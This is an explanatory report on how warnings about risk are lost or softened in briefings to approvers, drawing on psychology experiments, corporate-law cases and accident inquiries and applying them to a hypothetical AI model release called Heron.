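Readers can easily overlook a sample size among other facts. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 US local officials pairs of invented programme evaluations, each a table of 15 randomly varied features. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Raising the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added only 3.2 points. Using a randomised experiment, the strongest method on offer, instead of a focus group added 2.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Officials also rated the research as more trustworthy when the effect was large, although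 nothing else about it had changed. A striking result on the first page of a briefing may therefore make an approver less inclined to ask how it was obtained.

Only 0.7% of the officials whom Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, so the exact percentages may not hold for officials in general. In pilot studies, the researchers found no systematic difference between choices from tables with fewer than ten features and choices from tables with more than twenty. Which facts stand out seems to matter more than how many there are. Crowded slides can still do harm, as the Columbia accident investigators argued.

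### Gains, losses and percentages

"97% blocked" describes Heron's tests by what went right. In principle this should not matter to an approver, who can subtract 97 from 100.

Professionals can respond differently to the same statistic when it is worded differently. In a 1982 study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, physicians chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. 84% chose surgery when they read that 90% of patients survive the first month after it, but only half did when they read that 10% die in that month. Choosing a cancer treatment is very different from approving an AI release, but these physicians were trained and regularly saw statistics of this kind. The evidence from government is thinner. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, list the influence of framing on attitudes to risk among the biases that researchers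 have suspected or shown in policy decisions.

Stating an effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points can also influence what officials recommend. Suppose engineers could cut Heron's failure rate in long conversations from 15% to 10%. The author can correctly call this a fall of five percentage points or a one-third reduction. In a study of local officials by Spohn and colleagues, officials were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table gave the effect as a percentage change than when it used percentage points. Different ways of stating costs made little difference.

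Printing both rates, as in "from 15% to 10%", fixes this by showing the reader where the change starts and ends. This wording is also shorter than either alternative.

### One proposal or several

A briefing paper with a single proposal encourages the approver to judge whether it is good enough without anything to compare it with. Toma and Bell tested the effect of providing a comparison. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, the participants were 192 federal employees from 22 US agencies. They read about hypothetical programmes that differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted and whether they changed the outcomes that ultimately mattered. For each programme, they gave the highest cost at which they would support funding it.

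When a programme's impact doubled, the price officials put on it rose by much less. Toma and Bell measured an elasticity of 0.33, so doubling the impact raised the price by only about 26% (2 to the power 0.33 is 1.26). Showing two similar programmes side by side raised the elasticity to 0.59, so that doubling the impact raised the price by about 50%. An "impact calculator" that divided the total cost into a yearly cost per person raised the elasticity to about 0.53, even though officials could have done the division themselves.

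| | Elasticity | Rise in price when impact doubles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials, one programme at a time | 0.33 | 26% |
| Officials, with the calculator | 0.53 | 44% |
| Officials, two programmes side by side | 0.59 | 51% |
| Public, without an aid | 0.21 | 16% |
| Public, with an aid | 0.42 | 34% |

An elasticity of 1 is not necessarily right, because officials may have good reasons to value a programme for more than the number of people it helps, such as who those people are. But their values presumably did not change when they saw a second programme on the screen, so at least part of the insensitivity came from the difficulty of the task.

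For Heron, the equivalent would be a page that showed immediate release, a limited release and a month's delay side by side, with the expected failures and cost of each. This is a fairly modest extrapolation, since nobody in these experiments approved an AI model. The format also gives the page's author some power over the decision. Toma and Bell assigned the programmes' features at random, but a manager who wants a release can choose a weak alternative to put next to it.

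Even an honest comparison can leave out the most important number, which is how likely each option is to succeed. When General Stanley McChrystal asked for 40,000 more soldiers for Afghanistan in 2009, he told Obama that this offered "the best prospect for success". As Friedman and colleagues point out, the best available prospect might still not justify sending them. An approver needs to see each option's chance of success as well as the ranking, and the options should include doing nothing.

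### Were these real decision-makers?

Most participants would write or pass on briefings more often than approve them. In Spohn and colleagues' study, 2.5% were elected officials and 39% were frontline workers or other staff. Vivalt and Coville argue that such people matter because senior policymakers often lack time to read research and rely on their briefings. The findings are therefore good evidence about what happens to information before it reaches senior decision-makers, but weaker evidence about what those decision-makers approve.

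Studies of working officials give some support for the effects of numerical risk estimates, percentage changes and side-by-side display, and McNeil tested how physicians responded to survival and death rates. The advice to print a number next to each probability word rests more on studies of the general public. The decisions were also hypothetical, apart from the small fund in Vivalt and Coville's study, so a colonel rating a hostage raid did not have to face the hostages' families or a superior who wanted a particular answer.

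### When AI writes the summary

Authors can now use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to condense their material. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten such models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the originals supported. Such conclusions often appear when a summary drops the details that limit a finding. In the Heron case, "the safeguards blocked 97% of attempts in tests without tools" might become "the safeguards block nearly all attacks", which sounds like a fair summary but omits that the tests were run without tools.

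Three of the ten models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Most of the ten did so even when the researchers asked them to be accurate. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so if 10% of human summaries overgeneralised, about 35% of the models' summaries would, which is 3.5 times as many.

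The models date from early 2025 or before, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so these figures, including the 73% error rate, are out of date. But we can't assume that progress has fixed the problem, because the newer models in Peters and Chin-Yee's test tended to do worse than the older ones.

Their study also concerned scientific texts, which differ from board papers in length, purpose and audience. Pantelides recommends drafting executive summaries with AI but did not measure what boards approve after reading them. A company could test its current model by having it condense fifty old risk reports and asking the specialists who wrote the originals to count how many of their stated limits survived. It could do the same with summaries written by its managers, for comparison.

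## Why do warnings drop out before they reach the approver?

Some warnings never reached Heron's chief executive, such as the one that engineers had loosened the filter, so clearer wording would not have helped her with them. Some people hold back bad news out of awkwardness or self-interest. Warnings can also get lost when everyone is acting in good faith, or when nobody has set up a way for the approver to hear them.

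### Telling Glenn Lester to call home

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser recruited people to compare deodorants. While each participant worked, an experimenter said that someone called Glenn Lester should call home about some very good news or, in other sessions, some very bad news. An actor playing Lester then arrived. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 participants told him about the call. When the news was good, 82% also told him so, but only 26% did when it was bad, even after he asked whether they knew anything else.

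Nearly everyone passed on the message, but when the news was bad, most didn't say so. An approver who reads "Concerns discussed" is in much the same position as Lester, because the phrase doesn't say what the concerns were.

Two years later, Tesser, Rosen and a colleague tested whether people also keep bad news from bystanders. They found that 85% of participants told a neutral third person about the call and whether the news was good or bad. When the person the news concerned came back instead, everyone passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. A warning about Heron could therefore be common knowledge among engineers long before anyone tells the executive whose launch it threatens.

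Bad news also tends to arrive late. In the experiments in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008), people had to tell someone else their score on a bogus test, and the lower the score, the longer they waited. They questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. A company whose staff behave this way will scrutinise failed safety tests more closely than passed ones.

Researchers disagree about whether people's reluctance to deliver bad news, called the MUM effect, is meant to protect themselves or the recipient. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes an experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson in which people were slower to deliver bad test results than good ones only if they believed the test-taker could see them. This suggests they were worried about how they looked. But in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost"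 postcards on public transport in five European cities. When the message was important, people returned more of the cards with good news in every city except Madrid, although they had no audience to impress. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) asked students to imagine telling a close friend about an exam result, and their reluctance depended mostly on fear of upsetting the friend.

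Staff writing to a boss probably have more reason to worry about themselves. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Their most common reason was fear of being seen or labelled negatively. One man said of holes in his organisation's research that "we generally don't say anything to the directors". The interviewees were part-time business students who volunteered, and a single instance was enough to be counted, so the 85% does not measure how many warnings go missing. But the fear has some basis. Warren (2019), in *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality*, reports research in which people liked the bearers of bad news less even when the bearers were not to blame for it.

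A clear duty to report may change people's behaviour. Head and colleagues told students playing middle managers to pass on every budget decision to their subordinates, and expected them to send refusals by memo. The students more often delivered refusals face to face. They were passing news down the hierarchy, but if people who write briefings have the same preference when reporting upwards, they will mention the worst results in conversation and leave them out of the written briefing. An approver who has only the briefing will miss them.

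Warnings may be most likely to drop out of reports on large, important projects. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 information-systems professionals working with government agencies, found that respondents were more likely to bias their reports when a project was large, important and poorly controlled. *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* cites a 2007 study that found bias, generally towards optimism, in more than 60% of the status reports examined.

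### An adviser who wants a different answer

A manager who has no trouble delivering bad news may still leave it out because he wants an earlier release than the approver would choose. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, works out how much an approver can learn from such an adviser. Their adviser can say anything because nobody can check it, whereas the author in Grossman and Milgrom's argument could stay silent but could not lie.

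Suppose engineers need between 0 and 100 days to fix a weakness in a model, with every length equally likely, and only the manager knows how many. The approver wants to delay the release for exactly that long, but the manager wants a delay 10 days shorter. Each person's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual delay and the one they want.

1. If the approver believed exact figures, a manager who knew that the fix would take 60 days would say 50. She would learn to add 10, so he would say 40, and so on. She cannot rely on exact figures.
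2. Vaguer advice can still work. Suppose she takes "a short delay" to mean anything up to 70 days and "a long delay" to mean 70 to 100. Her best response is the middle of the range, so she orders 35 days or 85.
3. If the fix takes exactly 70 days, the manager wants 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. If it takes less, he prefers 35, and if it takes more, he prefers 85. He therefore has no reason to misuse either phrase.

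The table shows the most that the manager can convey as their preferences move apart.

| How much shorter a delay the manager wants | Messages the approver can believe | Length of fix each message covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 days | Three | 0–53, 53–87 and 87–100 days |
| 10 days | Two | 0–70 and 70–100 days |
| 20 days | Two | 0–90 and 90–100 days |
| 25 days or more | One | 0–100 days, so she learns nothing |

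As the manager's bias grows, he uses "a short delay" to describe a wider range of delays. With a bias of 20 days, he uses the same phrase for a fix that takes a week and one that takes nearly three months.

This gives an approver a reason to ask for evidence she can check. "Residual risk is low" is hard to verify, so she can rely on it only as far as she trusts the author's motives. If the briefing instead says "9 of 60 long conversations" and includes the transcripts, an author who invented the figure could be caught. When a vice-president's office turns counts into adjectives, the approver can no longer easily check the claims.

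The adviser in the model misleads whenever doing so is advantageous and feels no guilt, which makes the adviser more calculating than many people are. The model shows how a conflict of interest can affect advice, but not how often it does.

### Who really decides?

When the manager in this example wants a delay 10 days shorter, the approver's root-mean-square error is about 18 days. If she let him choose the delay, she would be wrong by only 10 days each time. That would be better for her, at least if a delay that is too short does no more harm than one that is too long, but this is a poor assumption for a dangerous model.

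Approvers often give up control of decisions without meaning to. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each choose how hard to work to find out which projects are good. If the superior finds out, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it, because choosing blindly could leave her with something much worse.

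Suppose the approver learns enough to choose for herself in 20% of cases, and the manager learns enough to choose in 90%, independently of her. She then makes the choice in 20% of cases, he effectively makes it in 72% (0.8 × 0.9), and in the other 8% neither knows enough to act. She signs in 92% of cases, and most of those signatures approve his choice.

Checking more would give the approver back some control, but a manager who expects her to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so she might end up with fewer tests to read about. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior also accepts proposals because her interests and the subordinate's overlap enough to make accepting better than doing nothing. With an AI release, doing nothing may be the better choice, and the person who knows whether it is may also want to launch.

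### Four summaries in a row

Warnings can disappear even if everyone is impartial. Suppose four people summarise a report in turn, and each keeps a particular caveat with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the approver is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

If four people in turn each pass on 80% of the caveats they receive, the approver sees only about 41% of the original caveats, even though each person kept most of them. If the report has five caveats and each independently has that 41% chance of getting through, all five reach the approver only about 1% of the time. The 80% figure is invented, but the loss builds up quickly at any rate well below 100%.

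The calculation assumes that each person's choice to keep a caveat is independent of the others' choices. This fails when all four dislike the same kind of caveat. Suppose half the caveats are routine and everyone keeps them, while the other half are unwelcome and each person keeps them with probability 0.6. The first summariser still keeps 80% of caveats on average, and the share that survives all four summaries rises from 41% to 56%. But the approver sees every routine caveat and only 13% of the unwelcome ones. A company could therefore have a reassuring average survival rate while losing most of its serious warnings.

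Independence also fails if someone near the top goes back to the original report and restores what the others cut. A separate note from the specialist to the approver helps too. If the note has an 80% chance of arriving, regardless of what happens to the caveat in the summaries, the caveat gets through by at least one route about 88% of the time.

Whether a warning reaches the approver also depends on how employees get on with their supervisors. The Decision Lab describes a 1986 study in which Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed more than 300 employees in eight ranks of a public utility. Those who trusted their supervisor and found the supervisor's communication supportive were less likely to distort information, and especially less likely to withhold it. Those unsure of their own role distorted information more. The study relied on employees' own accounts of their behaviour, though Fulk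 and Mani promised them anonymity.

### Boards with no way to hear

Blue Bell, an American ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with the bacterium listeria, and three people died. In the year before the outbreak, management received ten reports of listeria, but a shareholder who sued said they never reached the board. The shareholder also said the board's minutes for that year never mentioned the reports, according to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019) notes that the company had no board committee on food safety.

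Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts often decide what directors owe shareholders. Under *Caremark* (1996), directors can be liable if, in bad faith, they make no effort to set up a system for reporting the company's main risks to them, or have one and ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the claim against Blue Bell's directors go ahead. Food safety is among the most important risks for a company that makes only ice cream, and the directors had allegedly made no real effort to monitor it.

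Boeing makes a more complicated product, but the alleged gap was similar. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), shareholders sued over two crashes of the 737 MAX. According to the D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), they alleged that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash of October 2018, and that it ignored warning signs between that crash and the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019. A reporting system would have addressed the first failure but not the second, since a board can receive a warning and do nothing about it.

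Neither judgment established what the directors had done, because at that stage a court takes the shareholders' allegations as true and asks whether the case can proceed. Boeing's case then settled for $237.5 million (JD Supra, *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*). *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places it in a series of similar cases that followed product-safety disasters. Shareholders have little reason to sue a board that hears nothing about safety if no disaster follows, so we cannot tell from court cases how common such boards are.

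The *Caremark* rule also requires little of boards. It penalises those that make no good-faith effort to be informed, whereas the earlier *Van Gorkom* case concerned directors who knew too little about one decision. A board could satisfy the *Caremark* rule with a quarterly safety report that omits half of the important information.

People below the board also have duties to pass information up. Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes that the court dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, its senior managers. But in a 2023 case about McDonald's, the same court held that officers also owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting warning signs upwards. In Australia, officers should give the board all the information they have that is material to its decision. The country's corporate regulator traces this duty to a 2005 judgment.

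### When 900 pages could be 130

That regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), examined seven large financial companies that did have reporting systems. For its *Director and officer oversight of non-financial risk report* (2019), ASIC interviewed 60 directors and executives and collected more than 29,000 documents. It looked mainly at the risk of breaking laws and rules, and concluded that management often buried important information in dense board packs.

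Packs for the boards' risk committees averaged 293 pages at the six companies for which ASIC gives figures. One company's packs averaged 703 pages, and the other five averaged 211. Committees received between 10 and 43 papers per meeting. One chair, whose directors had received 900 pages for a round of meetings, thought 130 would have been enough.

ASIC could not tell whether authors wrote such packs to inform directors or to avoid choosing what to leave out. An author who includes everything is hard to accuse of omission, even if nobody finds a warning hundreds of pages in. The threat of blame can therefore produce papers that are complete but too long to be useful.

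The order in which papers listed risks could also hide warnings. One chief risk officer's report mostly put risks rated green first and those over the company's limit later. Writers may find this order natural. The Association for Psychological Science's *GM and the Science of Burying Bad News* describes experiments by Angela Legg and Kate Sweeny in which people with good and bad news to give preferred to start with the good, while recipients overwhelmingly wanted the bad news first. Another company's compliance report listed its risks from most to least severe, and the committee's chair said the board had worked deliberately to achieve this.

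Many directors told ASIC that they got useful context by talking to managers. That context helps the people in the conversation, but others may never hear it. Six of the seven companies held closed sessions of their risk committees, usually without management, and only two of them consistently took minutes.

Better papers would not have fixed everything ASIC found. Management sometimes exceeded the board's own risk limits for years, and the board tacitly accepted this. ASIC did not test whether boards with shorter packs made better decisions, and it blamed length only where it was unnecessary.

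### Concealment or compression?

An investigator who finds that a warning never reached the approver still has to work out why, and the finished paper may not show the reason. The author may have concealed the warning because of what the approver might do with it, or cut it because he honestly thought other things mattered more.

Records of what the author knew and wrote at the time are usually the best evidence. An early draft that contained "9 of 60", followed by a request to soften it, points to concealment, while a template used for every model with room for only one number points to compression. What he told other people is also evidence. An author who warned his colleagues about the filter, then gave the approver an evasive answer when she asked about recent changes, would have trouble claiming he thought it unimportant.

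Investigators can also check whether a summary cut more unfavourable findings than favourable ones. Suppose a specialist's report has 20 findings of each kind, all of similar importance, and the summary keeps eight. If the author chose without regard to whether findings were favourable, the chance that all eight would be favourable is about 1 in 600. Such a result would be strong evidence of bias but not of intent, because people can hold back bad news with nothing obvious to gain, as they did with Glenn Lester.

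Missing records are harder to interpret. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) notes that the court thought it reasonable to infer that no evidence in the directors' favour existed if the documents Boeing produced contained none. This inference is close to Grossman and Milgrom's advice to treat silence as bad news, and it gives boards a reason to keep good records. But ASIC found that minutes were often brief and formulaic, so they could omit a warning that directors had discussed. A missing warning is stronger evidence that directors didn't discuss it if the company normally records such discussions.

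Sometimes a warning reaches one group of senior people but not another. Outside consultants warned of many of the problems with HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, before it failed at its launch in October 2013. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* cites reports that some senior White House officials heard about the warning in April. Lawmakers said that Congress was still told in September that the project was on track, and they accused the contractors and the administration of withholding information. Judging that accusation requires knowing whether the people who reassured Congress had seen the warning themselves, and whether they had good reason to think the problems were fixed.

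Hindsight makes this harder, because a caveat that looked minor before an accident can seem obviously important afterwards. If Heron's manager had written in an email at the time that he expected the engineers' loosening of the filter to have little effect, his explanation would be fairly believable. If he first gave it after an attack, investigators would have only his word for it.

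## What is lost when approval is given outside a scheduled meeting?

Heron's chief executive approved the release by replying to an email on a Friday evening. If she had met the testers first, she could have asked what worried them, and one of the two who wanted a delay might have answered. Minutes might also have shown later what they told her. Organisations have several ways to approve something between scheduled meetings, and some leave less room than others for asking questions and recording the answers.

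### Six ways to approve something between meetings

The table gives the main forms, with an organisation that uses each or a rule that allows it.

| Form | Who sees the papers | How someone can object | What record remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circulated resolution (Indian companies) | Every director gets the draft and any necessary papers | Vote against it; a third of the directors can demand a meeting | The resolution, which the next meeting notes in its minutes |
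| Written consent (Delaware companies) | Every director gets a consent to sign, perhaps with no other papers | Refuse to sign | The signed consents, kept with the minutes |
| Notation vote (US Securities and Exchange Commission) | Every commissioner | Vote against it, or ask to discuss it together | Each commissioner's vote |
| Silence procedure (UN General Assembly during the pandemic) | Every member state gets the draft decision | Object before the deadline, at least 72 hours away | The decision, but nothing to show who read it |
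| Chair's action (many NHS boards) | The chair, the chief executive and the few members they consult | Those few can object beforehand, everyone else only afterwards | A report to the next meeting |
| Emergency meeting (almost any board) | Those who attend, if anyone has written papers in time | Speak or vote against it | Minutes, if someone takes them |

Not replying has a different effect under each of these forms. Suppose nine people must decide on Heron's release, seven say yes, and two are on holiday and never open the email. A written consent fails because it needs nine signatures. A circulated resolution passes under the Indian rule, which requires only a majority. Under a silence procedure, Heron would be approved even if none of the nine opened the email.

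Notation voting, in which the members of an agency vote separately on a circulated paper, can leave a better record than a meeting. Members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission often write comments with their votes, and the agency publishes them. But commissioners may also prefer notation voting because it lets them avoid deliberating in public. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 generally requires such agencies to meet in public, and voting separately does not count as a meeting.

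### Why can one Delaware director force a meeting?

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a board act without meeting only if every director consents in writing or electronically. It does not explain why, but the usual explanation comes from older company law, which let directors act only when assembled so that they would hear one another before deciding. Written consent is an exception for matters that no director wants to discuss, and a refusal to sign indicates that at least one director wants a discussion. Stockholders don't have to be unanimous. The Delaware Code's *Consent of stockholders or members in lieu of meeting* (2021) requires only as many written votes as they would need at a meeting, presumably because thousands of investors aren't expected to deliberate.

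If one director refuses to sign a written consent, the others can still approve the proposal at a meeting. On a board with seven seats, written consent requires all seven signatures, but at a meeting four directors make a quorum and three of those four can approve the proposal. Bylaws can lower the quorum to a third of the board. The law firm DLA Piper gives an example in which three of seven directors attend, some perhaps by phone, and two approve. The firm recommends at least 24 hours' notice of a meeting. With that notice, a lone objector has time to prepare and a chance to persuade colleagues, but if he cannot attend, they can approve the proposal without hearing him.

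George Farley was the last director on the three-seat board of a defence technology company when he tried to grant himself 25 million shares by written consent. Another director, who according to the company opposed issuing the shares, had resigned five days before Farley signed. In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* (Laster, 2020), the court held that the grant was invalid because Farley could not form a quorum alone, and could not avoid the quorum requirement by treating his own signature as unanimous consent. The law allowed him only to fill the empty seats (McLaughlin and McGovern, 2020).

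Unanimous approval is also weak evidence that anyone read the proposal carefully. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Streamlining board approvals* describes how lawyers tracked down directors for scanned signature pages. A director can return a signature page without opening the rest of the document.

### Does discussion bring out what people know?

Meetings are supposed to help because members know different things and can share them. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups do this by asking groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight strengths against four for each rival. In some groups, every member read all the information. In others, each member read about all of A's weaknesses but only two of A's strengths, a different two for each member. Psychologists call this a hidden profile,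 because the best choice becomes clear only if members pool what each of them alone knows.

The table compares students' preferences before discussion with what the groups chose. The middle column is a calculation of how often A would have won if the four members had simply voted, with ties broken at random.

| What members read | Individuals who preferred A | A wins a simple vote (calculated) | Groups that chose A after discussion |
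| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone read everything | 67% | 82% | 83% |
| Each read different strengths of A | 25% | 19% | 24% |

Discussion barely improved on a vote in either case. Each row covers only about 20 groups, so the gap between 19% and 24% could easily be chance. Giving every member the full information raised the share of groups that chose A much more, from 24% to 83%.

Later experiments have mostly found the same thing. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the information everyone had than of what only one member had. The difference was two standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than fully informed groups. Such figures are usually ratios of odds. If this one is, and 70% of fully informed groups succeed,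 about 23% of hidden-profile groups would. Groups that brought out more of their unshared information made better decisions.

Whether groups talked face to face or by computer made no detectable difference, so an approver probably loses little by discussing a proposal on a call. Delaware law also counts a call as a meeting if everyone on it can hear one another.

Disagreement seems to help groups make better decisions. In a 2006 experiment with 135 groups of three, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups whose members all preferred the same wrong option beforehand hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed did better, even when no member had initially preferred the right option. This supports the Delaware rule, which requires a meeting when someone disagrees.

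But these groups differed from real committees. Between them, the students had all the information they needed, whereas nine approvers who have each read Heron's one-page paper are missing the same facts. They could discuss it at length without discovering that engineers had loosened the filter. They would need an engineer in the room, and a meeting makes it easier to invite one. The students also could not ask for more evidence or postpone the choice, which may be the most useful things a committee can do.

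No published study seems to have directly compared similar decisions made in and outside meetings. Comparing real boards' records would not settle which works better, because boards tend to use written consent for routine business and keep difficult business for meetings. Decisions made by written consent might turn out better just because they were easier. A board could learn more by randomly assigning some moderate-risk decisions to a meeting or to written consent, then counting how many in each group it later reversed. It would need many decisions, though, and could hardly include its riskiest ones.

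### Twenty minutes on a Saturday

In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, agreed to sell it to Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, when the shares were trading at about $38. He called a board meeting for the next day, a Saturday, without telling most of the directors what it was about. He presented the deal orally for 20 minutes. The directors had no written summary and no valuation of the company, and the merger agreement arrived too late for them to study it. Van Gorkom also didn't tell them that he had suggested the $55 price himself. They approved the sale after about two hours. He signed the agreement that evening, although neither he nor any other director had read it.

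Stockholders sued, and in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for them by three votes to two. Courts normally leave business decisions alone under the business judgment rule, but the court found that the directors had lost this protection because they had been grossly negligent in informing themselves. The high price did not protect them, because directors who do not know what a company is worth cannot tell whether a premium over the market price is enough. The dissenting judges objected that the directors were experienced and already knew the company well.

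The directors had also cited a law that protects directors who rely on reports from their company's officers. The court accepted that a report could be oral, but said directors were entitled to "good faith, not blind, reliance" on it. Van Gorkom's talk did not qualify, partly because he had not read the agreement he was describing.

The case settled for $23.5 million, and directors were alarmed. In 1986 Delaware let companies amend their charters so that directors would not have to pay damages for carelessness, though they remained liable for disloyalty and bad faith. Many companies did. This is partly why the stockholders who later sued the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing had to allege bad faith. Boards also began to commission more outside opinions and keep fuller records. These practices probably made decisions easier to defend in court, but it is less clear that they made the decisions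 better.

### An Irish board's unfinished document

Trans Union's directors did meet, but without the papers. The board of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service, may have done much the same when it dismissed its chief executive, Anne O'Connor, in November 2026. This was a personnel decision, and parts of the story are still disputed.

O'Connor had been in the job for eight months when, on 18 November, she defended her handling of a controversy at Cork University Hospital before a parliamentary committee. According to The Irish Times, board members learned the next morning that they would meet that afternoon to consider her position, and they voted unanimously to remove her. The chair, Ciarán Devane, had been collecting views on her performance for a document of concerns that he meant to give her. He later told the committee that this had been "overtaken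 by events" (The Irish Times, *HSE accelerated O’Connor’s sacking over Cork hospital row*, 2026).

Some board members said afterwards that they had backed the dismissal and were now finding little or no paperwork to support it. The board says it set O'Connor objectives in March and formally reviewed her performance in June and October, according to The Irish Times' *Jennifer Carroll MacNeill ‘informally’ told of decision to sack HSE chief* (2026). Devane says he told her in October that she had lost the board's confidence. O'Connor says she did not know her job was at risk until she learned she had lost it, on a video call at 7.30am on Saturday 21 November.

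The HSE's finances were one of the board's reasons. More than a week after the vote, a board subcommittee received an analysis showing that daily spending in the HSE's regions was no higher in October than in the first quarter. The Irish Times' *Carroll MacNeill’s future in balance* (2026) reports that the analysis also projected an annual deficit of at least €910 million, well above the €780 million in extra health funding the government had planned. The figures might not have changed the outcome for O'Connor, but members could have discussed them before voting.

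The board met again on 23 November and reaffirmed its decision. This is weak evidence that the decision was right, because by then members would have had to reverse themselves in public. Devane conceded that the dismissal had been handled unfairly and resigned, Boland, Hickey and Moore reported in *LIVE*. The HSE agreed to pay O'Connor more than €760,000 and apologised for how it had dismissed her, but the board stood by its decision. On 3 December the opposition was preparing a motion of no confidence in the health minister for the following week, White (2026) reported in *Live*, and the prime minister was still backing her.

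Irish law requires the board to give a statement of reasons to a chief executive it removes, according to the prime minister, quoted in Finn (2026), *Taoiseach and Health Minister to face questions on sacking of HSE boss*. But a board can write that statement after it has voted, too late to help members decide.

### What can minutes prove?

A board that meets usually leaves more evidence for investigators. Mondaq describes a Delaware judgment of August 2026 in which directors gave conflicting testimony about whether they had discussed a particular matter. The matter was on the agenda for a two-day meeting and had its own slide. The court thought it unlikely that the board had skipped a whole section, and found that the directors had probably discussed it.

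No court could reason this way about nine signatures collected by email, because there is no meeting whose length or agenda might show how much thought the directors gave the decision. The signatures prove only that they consented. Their questions and the answers may survive only in their inboxes, and stockholders could have trouble getting them. In a second case decided the same day, stockholders pointed out that the minutes differed from the company's account of its merger talks and that some closed sessions seemed to have no minutes of their own. The court agreed that there were grounds to investigate, but a 2025 change in the law requires stockholders who want informal board materials to show by clear and convincing evidence that they need them, and these stockholders had not done so.

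Courts also notice how long a discussion seems to have lasted, judging by the minutes, so lawyers advise boards to give important matters more space in them. This makes minutes somewhat less reliable as evidence, because a company can write them with a future judge in mind. An approver who decides by email can leave a good record by replying with her reasons and the questions she asked, rather than just "Approved."

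### When waiting is the greater danger

Some risks grow while a committee waits to meet. If Blue Bell's managers had found listeria in a batch of ice cream, nobody would have wanted them to keep selling it until the next board meeting. An AI company can face the same problem when attackers find a weakness in a model that customers are already using.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each day that someone uses such a weakness to do serious harm, and the committee that can switch off the affected feature meets in ten days. The chance of harm before it meets is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An emergency call the next day would reduce this to 2%. Deciding by email within the hour would remove almost all of the risk, but the call already removes most of it and lets the approvers question an engineer. A call does not guarantee a good decision, as the teleconference on the night before the Challenger launch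 showed.

Urgency is a weaker argument when someone who wants approval sets the deadline. Pritzker told Trans Union to answer by Sunday evening, and the court pointed out that the directors faced no crisis or emergency. The HSE board wanted new leadership before winter, when a health service is under real pressure, but that does not obviously explain why members could not have had a few more days and a finished document.

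It also matters whether the approver can undo the decision. If a chair switches off a feature on her own authority and the committee disagrees a week later, engineers can switch it back on, and the company has lost a week of business from that feature. If she approves a release instead, the committee can withdraw the model but cannot undo what people have already done with it. If the company has published the model's weights (the files needed to run it), the committee cannot even withdraw the model.

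## What did accident inquiries find in the briefings?

After a fatal accident, investigators can collect the papers that approvers received and question the people who wrote them, so inquiries can establish in unusual detail what the briefings left out. One of the fullest inquiries examined the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. All seven crew members died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, thought it highly unlikely that officials would have approved the launch if they had known all the facts.

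### The night before the launch

Challenger's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the launch site in Florida would be far colder overnight than on any previous flight. They feared that the cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal the joints in time. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later compared using cold O-rings to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

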